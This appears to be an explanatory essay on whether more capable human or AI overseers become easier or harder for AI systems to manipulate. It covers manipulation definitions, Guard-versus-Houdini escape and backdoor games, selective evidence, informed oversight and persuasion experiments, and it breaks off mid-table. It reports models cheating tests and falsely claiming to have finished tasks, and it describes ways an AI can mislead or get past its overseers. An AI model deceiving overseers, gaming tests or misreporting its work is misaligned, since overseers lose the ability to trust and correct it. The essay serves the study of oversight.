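# Does greater cognitive capability make overseers more or less manipulable by AI?

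## What it means for an overseer to be capable, and to be manipulated

Developers train AI systems partly on judgements of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the standard methods, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated behaviour more likely. An *overseer* is a person, group or other AI system that judges an AI's outputs and whose verdict decides how developers train or use it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues noted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that this kind of training gives a system an incentive to obtain approval by any means that works, including manipulation.

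A natural remedy is a more capable overseer, but people disagree about whether it would help. One view is that ability protects overseers, because those who know more and reason better catch more false claims and bad arguments. The other view, which goes back to an online exchange in 2012, is that ability also exposes them. A reader who can follow a long technical argument may miss its flaw and accept it, while one who can't follow it will be unmoved. Similarly, an overseer who can predict the AI accurately may act on those predictions, so that the AI's dispositions affect the verdict even if it sends no message. If this view is right, removing barriers between the AI and its overseer becomes riskier as the overseer improves. Both views can be true, since a more capable overseer could be less likely to fail in any given way but have more ways to fail, so the dispute is about which effect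 is larger.

### Several abilities under one name

An overseer's *capability* is its ability to reach correct verdicts on the AI's outputs. This requires at least four abilities: checking claims, following long arguments, predicting other minds, and noticing one's own errors. Different ways of making an overseer more capable improve some of these more than others. Training mostly helps people check claims within the field taught, and with feedback on past mistakes it may also teach them when to doubt themselves. It does little to increase the length of argument they can hold in mind. Biological enhancement, still largely hypothetical at the strength this debate considers, would presumably improve memory and speed, which would help with following long arguments and predicting other minds. AI assistants check claims and break long material into pieces. Many copies of one overseer can divide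 the work, though they share blind spots. An AI judge that replaces the person reads far more than any human could, and if it resembles the AI under review, it may predict that AI unusually well.

A gain in one of these abilities can come with a loss in another. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 oversight-related questions, with and without AI help. They tested two forms of help, neither designed to mislead. One showed raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order. The other split the task into subtasks and filled in the answers the model was confident about. Overall accuracy, taking the majority or most common answer of three raters, was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. Accuracy rose on the questions that the comparison model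 got right, but on those it got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the drop, but it shows why an average score is a poor measure of an overseer.

Earlier results support this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the record of AI help for human judges promising but mixed: CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI output, did better than individual humans, but people working with it did not beat the AI alone.

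AI overseers show a similar split. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six frontier models tasks such as choosing a safe code change or avoiding a scam listing, and added an adviser whose hidden aim was to steer them wrong. Performance dropped by 40.6 percentage points on average. A model's performance without advice was only weakly correlated with its performance under bad advice (0.28, not statistically significant), though with 24 tasks in all, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the value of the advised action, the models could tell harmful advice from helpful advice reasonably well, but they often did not use this ability when choosing what to do.

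### What counts as manipulation

*Manipulation* is influence that changes an overseer's judgement or action in a way that does not depend on the conclusion being true, or on the action being good by the overseer's own standards. As a rough test, an AI's influence is manipulative if the same method would have led the overseer to accept the conclusion even if it were false.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families. Some define it as bypassing reason, which covers subliminal messages but not guilt trips, since the target of a guilt trip still deliberates. Some define it as trickery, which has trouble with nagging and peer pressure. Others include pressure short of coercion, usually as one kind of manipulation among several. The definition used here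 is closest to accounts that treat manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons. It includes nagging when the overseer gives in from weariness, because the same nagging would have worked for a bad output.

This definition leaves out intent and covertness, which many others include. Carroll and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system, but warn that a definition without it will include accidents. For oversight, that drawback seems worth accepting. If training has selected a confident tone because raters reward confidence, the bad ratings enter the next round of training whether or not the system planned them. The definition leaves out covertness because a rater can know that a chatbot is flattering them and still score it higher. Carroll and colleagues, however, think covertness is likely a prerequisite for manipulation, and the *International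 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, while adding that researchers dispute where legitimate influence ends.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons and leaving room for reflection, so, unlike manipulation, it succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. They and Carroll and colleagues treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works by deliberately causing false beliefs. If an AI forges test results, that is manipulation even when the software works, because the forgery would have been just as persuasive if the software were broken.

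Open threats are coercion rather than manipulation. They leave a person with only one acceptable choice but don't impair the person's reasoning. A threatened overseer sees the options correctly and takes the least bad one. The verdict then carries no information about the AI's work, but the overseer knows this and may be able to tell someone. Ordinary error isn't manipulation either, because when a tired reviewer overlooks a bug, the AI has contributed nothing to the mistake beyond the bug.

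The definition also requires the influence to succeed, so an attempt that leaves the overseer unmoved does not count as manipulation. The number of attempts is a poor measure of how many succeed. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

### Three hard cases

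Suppose an AI gives its overseer a sound argument only because acceptance suits the AI. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that this can be manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, a person plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and until then gives the victim good advice and sound arguments to build trust. The person then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin holds that the victim was still manipulated the whole time, since the person cared only about what the advice and arguments would achieve.

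The definition above instead separates two judgements in this case. An overseer who accepts a sound argument because it is sound has not been manipulated, since that judgement depends on the truth. The manipulation is in the overseer's growing belief that the source will be reliable when it matters, because the same good behaviour would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. Checking each argument more carefully protects the first judgement but not the second, and may even make trust grow faster, because every check finds the argument sound.

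The second case is a report in which every statement is true but the selection is meant to mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and mentions recent crashes that really happened. A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, suggests that AI persuasion may often take this form, with the AI highlighting some evidence and omitting the rest. Suppose that 90% of the test results from a sound system are favourable, and 60% of those from an unsound one. Ten results drawn at random would all be favourable about 35% of the time with the sound system (0.9 to the tenth power) and 0.6% of the time with the unsound one, so such a sample favours soundness by about 58 to 1. But if the AI picks ten results because they are favourable, it can find them in either system's log, so they are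 no evidence of soundness. An overseer who mistakes them for a random sample would raise the odds that the system is sound by a factor of 58 for no good reason. Checking the ten results one by one would not help, since all of them are genuine, but asking how they were chosen would.

In the third case, the AI makes no threat, but the overseer predicts that it would retaliate against a bad rating and so gives a good one. If the prediction is correct, the overseer has weighed real consequences, and this is coercion without a message. If the AI would never retaliate but has cultivated the impression that it would, this is manipulation. If the overseer misread the AI with no encouragement from it, this is a mistake. In each situation, an outside auditor would see a favourable rating and no suspicious text.

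The right label can depend on facts that nobody has, so a wider term is useful. A *channel of influence* is any route by which facts about the AI can change what the overseer does, including the overseer's own predictions of the AI. Channels include honest persuasion, rumours about the AI, its finished work, and the people it has already convinced. The forum post gives the example of a politician who hears the same false claim from an AI, a chief of staff, a think-tank report and constituents' emails, when much of the apparent corroboration traces back to AI.

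### The overseer's level and the capability gap

The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the AI and its overseer. Writers easily confuse the gap with the overseer's own ability, because a more capable overseer means a smaller gap as long as the AI stays the same. If the AI improves too, the gap may not shrink even though the overseer has become more capable.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to see this. They set language models against each other in games where a "Guard" tries to oversee and a "Houdini" tries to get past it, and rated each role on the Elo scale familiar from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)), where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. Each rating depends on general ability: flat below some minimum, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once more ability brings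 no benefit. Write g for the Guard's general ability, Δ for the gap, m_G and m_H for the slopes of the two lines, and a_G and a_H for their starting heights. In the rising region,

E_H − E_G = (a_H − a_G) + (m_H − m_G)g + m_H Δ.

If both sides improve by the same amount, the gap Δ stays constant and only the difference between their slopes matters. With made-up slopes of 1 for the Guard and 1.5 for the Houdini, and a 50% chance of winning for each at the start, raising only the Guard by 400 points increases its chance to 91%, whereas raising both by 400 points reduces it to 24%. So the claim that more capable overseers are harder to fool is true in the first case but false in the second, even though the overseer is the same.

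The measured slopes differed by task. In one debate test, the judge's rating rose with ability while the debaters' stayed flat, which favours oversight. In a game about hiding malicious code, the side hiding it gained more from ability than the side looking for it. Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, could supervise a system 400 points above the first. With the best number of links, success ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape to 51.7% in debate, where random guessing would score 50%. Success generally fell as the gap widened.

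Their general curve can flatten but never turn downward, so it cannot represent an overseer who becomes worse at the job by becoming smarter. The curve can therefore help answer the question about gaps, but it cannot settle the question about levels.

A gap in persuasive power need not be a gap in reasoning, either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's policy views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This limit did not make the participants any better at reasoning, and the AI still shifted their views considerably, by about as much as the coached debaters did.

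The AI's side of the gap, like the overseer's, can't be reduced to a single number. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 ranked among the top two of fifteen models on four of five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. The low manipulation rankings partly reflect unwillingness to manipulate. On one of the manipulative tests, scoring only the attempts in which models argued as asked brought the ranking back in line with general capability. A model with a low manipulation score may therefore be able to manipulate well but decline to do so.

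### Counting channels

Capping what the AI may write and forbidding overseers to simulate the AI are both *separation safeguards*, rules or designs that keep the AI from influencing its overseers. They work by closing or narrowing channels of influence, and a small model shows what can be gained or lost by opening those channels.

Let p_i be the probability that channel i succeeds, meaning that over some fixed period it moves the overseer to a wrong verdict. If the channels are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

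R = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

A weaker overseer might have three channels through which it can be manipulated, each with a 10% chance of working, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A stronger overseer might cut the risk on those three to 4% each, but its abilities might open four new channels at 5% each, such as arguments too long for the weaker overseer to follow or predictions it could not have made. Its total risk is 1 − 0.96³ × 0.95⁴, or 27.9%, which is slightly higher even though it is safer on every channel the two share. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

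The result is also sensitive to the number of new channels and their probabilities. With three new channels instead of four, the stronger overseer's risk drops to 24.1%. With four, the break-even point is about 4.7% per new channel. A "new" channel is one whose probability was zero, or nearly zero, for the weaker overseer, so evidence about how each p_i changes with ability could help settle the disagreement. People who think ability protects overseers expect the existing p_i to fall, while those who think it exposes them expect enough new channels, or large enough ones, to outweigh that improvement.

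Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Engels and colleagues multiply probabilities in a similar way along their chain of overseers, and warn that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. Here it can reverse the ranking:

| How the channels' successes relate | Weaker overseer | Stronger overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.1% | 27.9% |
| Overlap as much as possible | 10% | 5% |
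| Never coincide | 30% | 32% |

If a single weakness, such as a general readiness to trust the AI, caused every failure, we would expect overlap. Only overseers with that weakness would succumb, and they would do so through several channels, so extra channels would add little. New channels add most when each exploits a different weakness. Misplaced trust in a source and accurate prediction of a threat look like different weaknesses, but no experiment described here tested whether the same overseers have both.

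## How capability helps: checking claims and detecting deception

The view that ability protects overseers rests on an argument with three premises.

1. Manipulating an overseer usually takes a false or unsupported step, such as an invented test result or a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence.
2. A more capable overseer finds more of these steps.
3. The AI's attempts therefore succeed less often, which leaves it with less to gain by trying.

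If all three hold, a better overseer benefits twice, because it catches more of the deception it meets and also meets less of it.

### Finding the false step

An overseer can find the false step in a forged test result by running the test again. The selective report described earlier contains no false step, because the mistake is the overseer's own assumption about how the AI chose the results. The first premise can cover this case if the overseer's inferences count as steps, but then the overseer has to check its own reasoning as well as the AI's text. Nagging is still an exception, because it wears the overseer down without offering any reasoning to check.

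A similar problem can arise even when nobody selects the evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. That research has to end in an overall judgement of how likely the next AI is to be scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden objective. Suppose ten papers each report evidence against scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Each paper may be sound given the theory, yet an overseer who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

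A made-up example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the overseer initially thinks the AI is 50% likely to be scheming, and each paper is certain to be favourable if the AI is not scheming and 50% likely to be favourable if it is. Ten independent favourable papers would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if the theory the papers share has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten would then be favourable whether or not the AI is scheming, the probability is about 9%. An overseer who repeated every experiment would find no errors and could still underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 90. Greater ability might help the overseer notice the shared assumption, but that is a different skill from checking the papers.

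### Knowing what the AI knows

Detection depends on information as well as ability, which the second premise overlooks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in posts on what he called adequate oversight and informed oversight, which require the overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows about its action. In his initial example, an overseer wants to train an AI to make original art but can't tell original work from plagiarism. Even an overseer with much better taste and a much quicker mind may mistake a copy of an obscure picture for original work if it has never seen the picture.

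Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version in which a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output y, the function U(y) measures how good that output really is by B's standards, and B pays a reward B(y). From A's point of view, maximising the reward is the same as maximising U if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict where B's estimate will be wrong. To see why, write e(y) for the error that A expects in B's estimate. Then, by A's own reckoning,

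expected reward = expected value of U(y) + e(y).

If the overseer's error, meaning the reward an output gets minus its value to the overseer, is the same for every output, then the output with the highest expected reward is also the best one. If the error varies, the AI can get more reward by choosing outputs that the overseer overrates. Suppose an original picture has a value of 60 to the overseer and gets a reward of 60, while a copy has a value of 10 but gets a reward of 90 when the overseer mistakes it for an original. The error is 0 for the original and 80 for the copy, so an overseer who never recognises copies will train the AI to make them.

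This standard is less demanding than perfect judgement. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates Christiano's goal as an agent that maximises U "to the best of A's ability". B needs to know only what A knows about the picture it made, not which picture would be best. But superior intelligence doesn't guarantee even that knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, criticises a related assumption. Earlier theory about whether an AI would let people switch it off assumed that humans know everything the AI knows, whereas in practice an AI might have vast amounts of private information.

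Ability still helps an overseer acquire the missing knowledge. A capable overseer can search for earlier pictures, notice a change of style or ask to see sketches. If the information is out of reach, though, the overseer can either reward whatever looks good, including copies, or reward only what it can confirm is original and leave good work unrewarded when it can't verify it.

The agent could also explain its own work. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses Christiano's idea of rewarding an agent with the overseer's evaluation plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. But a good explanation sometimes lowers the evaluation. In the example above, an agent that admits to copying would lose 90 points if admitted copies earn nothing, so the bonus for a full explanation would have to exceed 90. The overseer would also have to recognise a full explanation,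 which is hard if it doesn't know what the agent has left out.

A more direct remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking. According to *informed oversight* (the LessWrong copy of the Arbital entry), this would let the overseer use all the information the agent has, but the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent's mind works. The easiest way to see the thinking of today's models has been to read the reasoning they write out before answering, but this is becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

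Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by independent methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When these tools work, they give an overseer more information without making it more intelligent.

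### What the oversight games measured

The games that Engels and colleagues ran test the second premise more directly, because the same language models played both Guard and Houdini. There were four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the Guards, try to identify one hidden opponent through discussion and votes.
- **Debate.** Two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks one. The judge is the Guard.
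- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini adds hidden behaviour to a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

The researchers used 14 models and took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. They paired Guards with Houdinis and recorded how often each Guard won. They then gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, choosing the ratings that best fitted the wins and losses.

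Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. By the win formula given earlier, the Guard's odds of winning are 10^((E_G − E_H)/400). Equal ratings mean even odds, a 200-point lead gives the Guard odds of about 3 to 1, and a 400-point lead gives 10 to 1.

The last step was to plot ratings in each game against general ability. Engels and colleagues fitted the curve described earlier, or a simpler version when the data did not justify the full one. They first tried this on a counting game with a known winning strategy, where ratings stopped rising once models had found the strategy. An overseer with a complete method for checking a task likewise has nothing to gain from further ability. The four oversight games have no such method, and their results differed:

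| Game | Guard's rating as its ability rises | Houdini's rating as its ability rises | If both improve equally | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | Favours Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | Favours Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | Favours Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | Favours Guard | 9.4% |

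If the overseer improves and the AI does not, the Guard's chance of winning rises in all four games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code. If both improve by the same amount, the Guard's chance rises in three games and falls in Backdoor Code. Mafia is the best evidence here for the argument that capability protects overseers, because it is a game of lying and detecting lies, and the villagers gained more from general ability than the liar did.

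Two of the other results mean less than they seem to. In Debate, both debaters count as Houdinis, even though one is arguing for the right answer. A stronger pair argues both sides better, which may be why the debaters' line is flat, and one persuasive AI with no opponent might be much harder to judge. The judge's improvement also varied across the four question sets and was close to zero on one of them. In Backdoor Code, the steep Houdini line is less discouraging than it looks, because the extra wins came from better programming, not better concealment. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard.

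The success rates in the last column are for the chain of overseers described earlier, in which every check has to succeed. Suppose both roles gain one point in the game for each point of general ability, and a target with 400 more points of general ability than the first Guard is its equal in the game. Checking the target directly then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate overseer, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediates, the chance that all three checks succeed falls to 56%.

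Adding steps helps in this example because the game favours the Guard when both sides have equal ability. If the target were instead 600 points ahead in the game, one direct check would succeed 3% of the time and a chain of two checks less than 1% of the time. A more capable AI overseer is useful only if the people relying on it can trust it, and determining whether they can is also an oversight problem.

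The percentages are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a gap of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap assume that the fitted lines continue. The Debate figure is not comparable with the others because it is barely better than guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. Engels and colleagues ran the experiments in early 2025 and prompted the models to act as adversaries, so the slopes may differ for current models or for models that became deceptive through training.

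When overseers and AI models both improve, the overseers' tests can go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. But in a study it describes, models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

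### The errors that review leaves behind

The games end with the Guard's verdict, but in training an overseer's verdict also shapes what the AI produces next. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes an AI's work look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without anyone intending it, and they set deliberate sabotage aside. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically mistaken ways, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about an AI's behaviour elsewhere.

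If they are right, a better reviewer faces different errors as well as fewer of them. Imagine that an AI makes 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones:

| | Ordinary reviewer | Better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors caught | 95% | 99% |
| Subtle errors caught | 20% | 40% |
| Obvious errors left | 5 | 1 |
| Subtle errors left | 8 | 6 |
| Subtle share of what is left | 62% | 86% |

The better reviewer misses 7 errors instead of 13, but a larger share of them are subtle. If training then reinforces whatever passed review, later errors will increasingly be subtle. The ordinary reviewer caught 88% of the errors in the first batch and the better reviewer caught 94%, but if only subtle errors remain, they will catch 20% and 40%. After enough training, an overseer's success depends mostly on how often they miss the kind of error they are worst at catching, and getting better at catching obvious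 errors adds almost nothing.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes how a well-intentioned organisation could bring this about. Its staff notice a problem and train it away without fixing its cause, which makes the problem harder to notice. The essay also discusses the objection that ordinary organisations create such incentives all the time and society has survived. The essay's response is that they do create them, and that large organisations are notorious for hiding problems at every level, often without anyone consciously trying to.

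Reviewers' experience with human mistakes may not help much either. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make errors that people would not, such as naming a file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They think selecting and training better judges, or giving them better procedures, will probably not be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They support this with argument rather than measurement, and do not estimate how quickly training shifts errors towards reviewers' blind spots or how much a better reviewer slows the shift.

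Defenders of the protective argument can reply that each error an overseer learns to catch still makes misleading it less rewarding. In the art example, original work earns a reward of 60, and a copy earns 90 if it passes and nothing if the overseer catches it, so copying earns more on average only if the overseer misses more than two thirds of copies. Suppose the AI copies only obscure pictures, and the ordinary reviewer misses 80% of these. A copy then earns 72 on average, more than original work. The better reviewer misses 60%, so a copy earns 54 on average, and training now favours original pictures even though most copies would still pass. The third premise can therefore hold long before the overseer catches everything. The AI doesn't have to know how good its overseer is, since training on the rewards can have the same effect.

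In this example, better detection doesn't change which strategy earns more until it crosses the threshold. If an overseer improves from missing 80% of obscure copies to missing 70%, a copy is worth 63, which is still more than honest work earns. The threshold also depends on what honest work earns. If the commission is so hard that an honest attempt earns only 40, copying earns more even under the better reviewer.

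Developers' own figures from 2026, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, fit this pattern. On coding tasks that the models could not complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. When honest work can't succeed, a model may do better by submitting a false result, even if the chance of it being accepted is small. Overseers can respond by catching more cheating or by rewarding honest reports of failure. In the example, a reward of 55 for admitting that the commission is too hard would be just enough to make copying the worse choice under the better reviewer.

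How well the reply holds in practice depends partly on whether later evidence exposes the errors that review missed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, is fairly optimistic about experimental work on alignment, because much of it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues answer that science owes much of this record to later experiments, which expose bad judgements and lead researchers to revise them. An overly favourable verdict on a dangerous AI could lead its developers to deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, and correcting it might then be too late.

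## Understanding an argument and yielding to it

Catching errors is only one effect of ability, which also lets overseers follow misleading arguments that would have meant nothing to them before. In 1968 the social psychologist William McGuire proposed a model of persuasion that puts both effects in one formula:

chance of persuasion = chance of reception × chance of yielding after reception.

Reception means paying attention to a message and understanding it. Yielding means accepting its conclusion. In McGuire's account, intelligence increases reception but reduces yielding, because intelligent people understand more of what they read but also find more of its weaknesses.

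Suppose an AI gives three overseers the same misleading argument for releasing an unsafe model, either as a long technical paper or in a simple version that nearly anyone can follow. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Weaker overseer | Middle overseer | Stronger overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding, once they understand | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reception of the hard version | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| **Persuaded by the hard version** | **0.24** | **0.42** | **0.285** |
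| Reception of the simple version | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Persuaded by the simple version** | **0.76** | **0.57** | **0.285** |

Overseers of middling ability are most at risk from the hard version of the argument, because they understand enough to follow it but not enough to see what is wrong with it. The risk from the simple version falls steadily as ability rises.

Extra ability increases the risk whenever reception grows by a larger factor than yielding shrinks. Between the weaker and the middle overseer, reception of the hard version grows by a factor of 2.3 while yielding falls by only a quarter, so the risk rises. Between the middle and the stronger overseer, reception grows by a factor of 1.4 and yielding halves, so the risk falls. Reception can't exceed 1, so enough ability protects the overseer against any single message, as long as yielding keeps falling. But with a harder message,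 the risk peaks at a higher level of ability. If the three overseers had chances of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.8 of following an even harder argument, their risks would be 0.016, 0.12 and 0.24, and the strongest would be most at risk.

### When the AI can choose its message

Failing to understand an argument protects an overseer only if the AI can't simplify it. In the table, both versions are equally convincing to those who understand them, so an AI that wants to persuade the weaker overseer would send the simple one. In practice, an argument may lose some force when the AI simplifies it. Let s be the fraction of the original yielding that remains. The simple version then persuades the weaker overseer with probability 0.76s, compared with 0.24 for the hard version, so it works better when s is above about 0.32. For the middle overseer, s must be above 0.74. If the AI picks the better version for each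 target, the weaker overseer is the easiest to persuade when s is above 0.55, and the middle overseer is the easiest when s is lower.

The disagreement about capable overseers therefore depends partly on how much misleading material has to be hard to follow in order to work. Some of it does. If a forty-page safety argument has a subtle mistake on page thirty, shortening it to one paragraph would either expose the mistake or reduce the argument to a bare assertion. Similarly, a threat that the overseer has to work out unaided can't influence one who is unable to do the reasoning. But a false statement that the tests went well, along with a reminder that the deadline is Friday, can mislead an overseer without being hard to follow.

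Repetition can also make up for a lack of understanding. The political scientist John Zaller drew on McGuire's work for a model of public opinion in which political awareness has roughly the role that intelligence has here. *The RAS Model* explains that awareness matters less when a message is more intense and familiar, and that a very intense and familiar one should reach even the least aware people. An AI that can deliver the same claim through many people and documents may not have to simplify it.

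McGuire's formula also leaves out people who accept a conclusion without following the argument for it. Chaiken (1980) objected that much research had assumed persuasion must work through reception or yielding, and emphasised simple rules of thumb instead, such as trusting experts. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) write in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who know little about an issue may find it hard to analyse arguments critically, and are therefore likely to rely on superficial cues such as who is speaking.

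A second term can represent this. If R is the chance of reception, Y the chance of yielding, and H the chance that someone who did not follow the argument accepts its conclusion anyway, then

chance of persuasion = R × Y + (1 − R) × H.

When H is 0.3, the hard version persuades the weaker, middle and stronger overseers with probabilities of 0.45, 0.51 and 0.30. When H is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.31. Once H passes 0.45, the weaker overseer is the easiest to persuade even with the hard version, because trust can lead it to accept an argument it doesn't understand.

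An AI with a good record could easily push H that high. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician concludes that it is best to listen when the AI pushes back. The politician no longer needs to understand the AI's next warning to act on it, and that warning may be false.

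Overseers must also use their ability for it to reduce yielding. Briñol and Petty's *Individual Differences in Attitude Change* describes a trait called need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thought. People with more of it tend to judge a message by the quality of its information. But when people want to be accurate and can't think carefully, because of noise or distraction for example, they look for cues such as the credibility of the source. An able overseer with two hundred outputs to review in a morning may therefore behave much like a less able one.

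Careful thought can also make a mistake harder to reverse. Briñol and Petty write that attitudes formed through extensive thinking tend to be strong, whether or not they are grounded in reality. A capable overseer who works through a long, misleading argument and accepts it may hold the conclusion more firmly than someone who took the AI's word for it.

### What experiments on people found

The most direct test of McGuire's idea is a 1992 meta-analysis by Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood, which pooled earlier studies of how intelligence and self-esteem affect people's susceptibility to influence. They found that less intelligent people were easier to influence. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem, a pattern McGuire's formula allows. The formula predicts the intelligence result when nearly everyone can follow the message. The result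 doesn't show what happens when only some people can follow the argument, and comparing a lower-intelligence group with a higher one can miss a peak in susceptibility between them.

Intelligence does not necessarily make people immune to persuasion, either. Across 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that political information shifted people's views slightly in the direction it supported, whatever their background, starting beliefs or ideology. Most of the changes lasted at least ten days. This does not show that every group's views shifted by the same amount.

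Recent experiments with AI let the persuader adapt to each listener. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In the first two studies, AI systems writing at full length and speed moved people an average of 13.9 points relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

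The experts in these studies were the persuaders. The researchers did not test whether a champion debater is harder to persuade than anyone else, which would be more informative about oversight. Two of the 14 listener characteristics they examined reliably changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. These were how much people already agreed with the position and how much they knew about the issue. The lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable listeners and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. This is some evidence that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion, but the lead would also shrink if knowledgeable listeners resisted the AI no better and found the human persuaders more convincing. The main results include no separate figure for education, intelligence or reflectiveness.

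More worryingly, participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In McGuire's terms, people received the claims but could not do the checking that should have made them less likely to yield to the false ones.

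The number of claims the AI made may be part of the reason. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. At three minutes per claim, an overseer would need almost two hours to check all 37, and one who worked twice as fast would still need nearly an hour. So limiting the number of claims could help an overseer more than a large gain in ability would.

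When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer's verdict can be used to train a model or approve a release the same day.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied policy positions, on which people can reasonably disagree. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer to testing manipulation in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In their first three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-4o then argued either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

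| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
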